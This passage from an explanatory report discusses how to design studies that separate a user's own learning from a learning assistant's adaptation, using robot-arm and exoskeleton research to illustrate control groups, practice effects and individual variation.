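A simple before-and-after study would show a drop of 75 percentage points, from 90% to 15%. In the table, 50 to 55 points of this come from the software and 20 to 25 from the person. The split is approximate because the newcomers would be using software that had learned someone else's habits, and because the experienced operator practiced with an assistant that was gradually doing more.

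Another group would have to use the first-day software for all eight weeks to show what practice does when the assistant does not change. Tao and colleagues used a fixed version of ILSA in this way, but for only four attempts per task. Over eight weeks, this group would steer more and so get more practice, and some might give up. Comparing the two groups would show the total effect of giving people a learning assistant, including any skill they fail to build, which is what a hospital needs to know when choosing between two arms.

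A two-group comparison would not show whether people respond to the assistant's learning or just to getting more help. To tell these apart, researchers could add a third group whose assistant takes over more of the work on the same schedule as the learning group's assistant, whatever the user does.

Practice effects can be large. *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* followed people who walked with a heavy load while wearing a powered suit that assisted their hips. In the first session, the suit reduced the energy they used to walk by 6.2% compared with having it switched off. By the fifth session, within 20 days, the reduction was 10.3%. Nearly all of the gain came by the third session, and it remained five months later. If the suit's software had also been learning, its makers might have mistaken the whole improvement for an effect of the software.

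In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) separated the person's learning from changes in the machine. Fifteen people with no experience of exoskeletons trained with a pair on their ankles for five or six days, and for one group the researchers tuned the assistance to the individual. Every day, all participants also walked with the same generic assistance. Any improvement in that daily test had to come from the person, because the machine's settings never changed. Stanford University (2021) summarised the main result by saying that training plays "a remarkably significant role" in how well exoskeletons help.

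A study of a learning robot arm could copy this design by having participants use the first-day version of the software for a few minutes every week. The exoskeleton work also suggests that a changing assistant can affect how fast its user learns. According to *Understanding the human contribution to the human-exoskeleton system*, a thesis on the same research, moderate variation speeds up adaptation, but too much prevents people from learning. It also concludes that the usual training periods are much too short. *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics* notes that exoskeleton researchers have no standard for how long people should practise before a test, which makes it hard to compare results or apply them to long-term use.

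Differences between users make small studies unreliable. In the cup experiment, 7 of the 30 people failed all of their first four attempts, and 5 succeeded at least three times. With ten people per group, chance could easily put most of the skilled ones in one group. Researchers can balance the groups or correct for the difference if they first test everyone without assistance.

Averages can also hide differences between individuals. If half the users of a learning arm still steer 90% of the time after eight weeks and the other half steer 10%, the average is 50%, although no user steers close to half the time. Users who have almost stopped steering are the most likely to need help if the arm fails, so a study should report each person's results over time.
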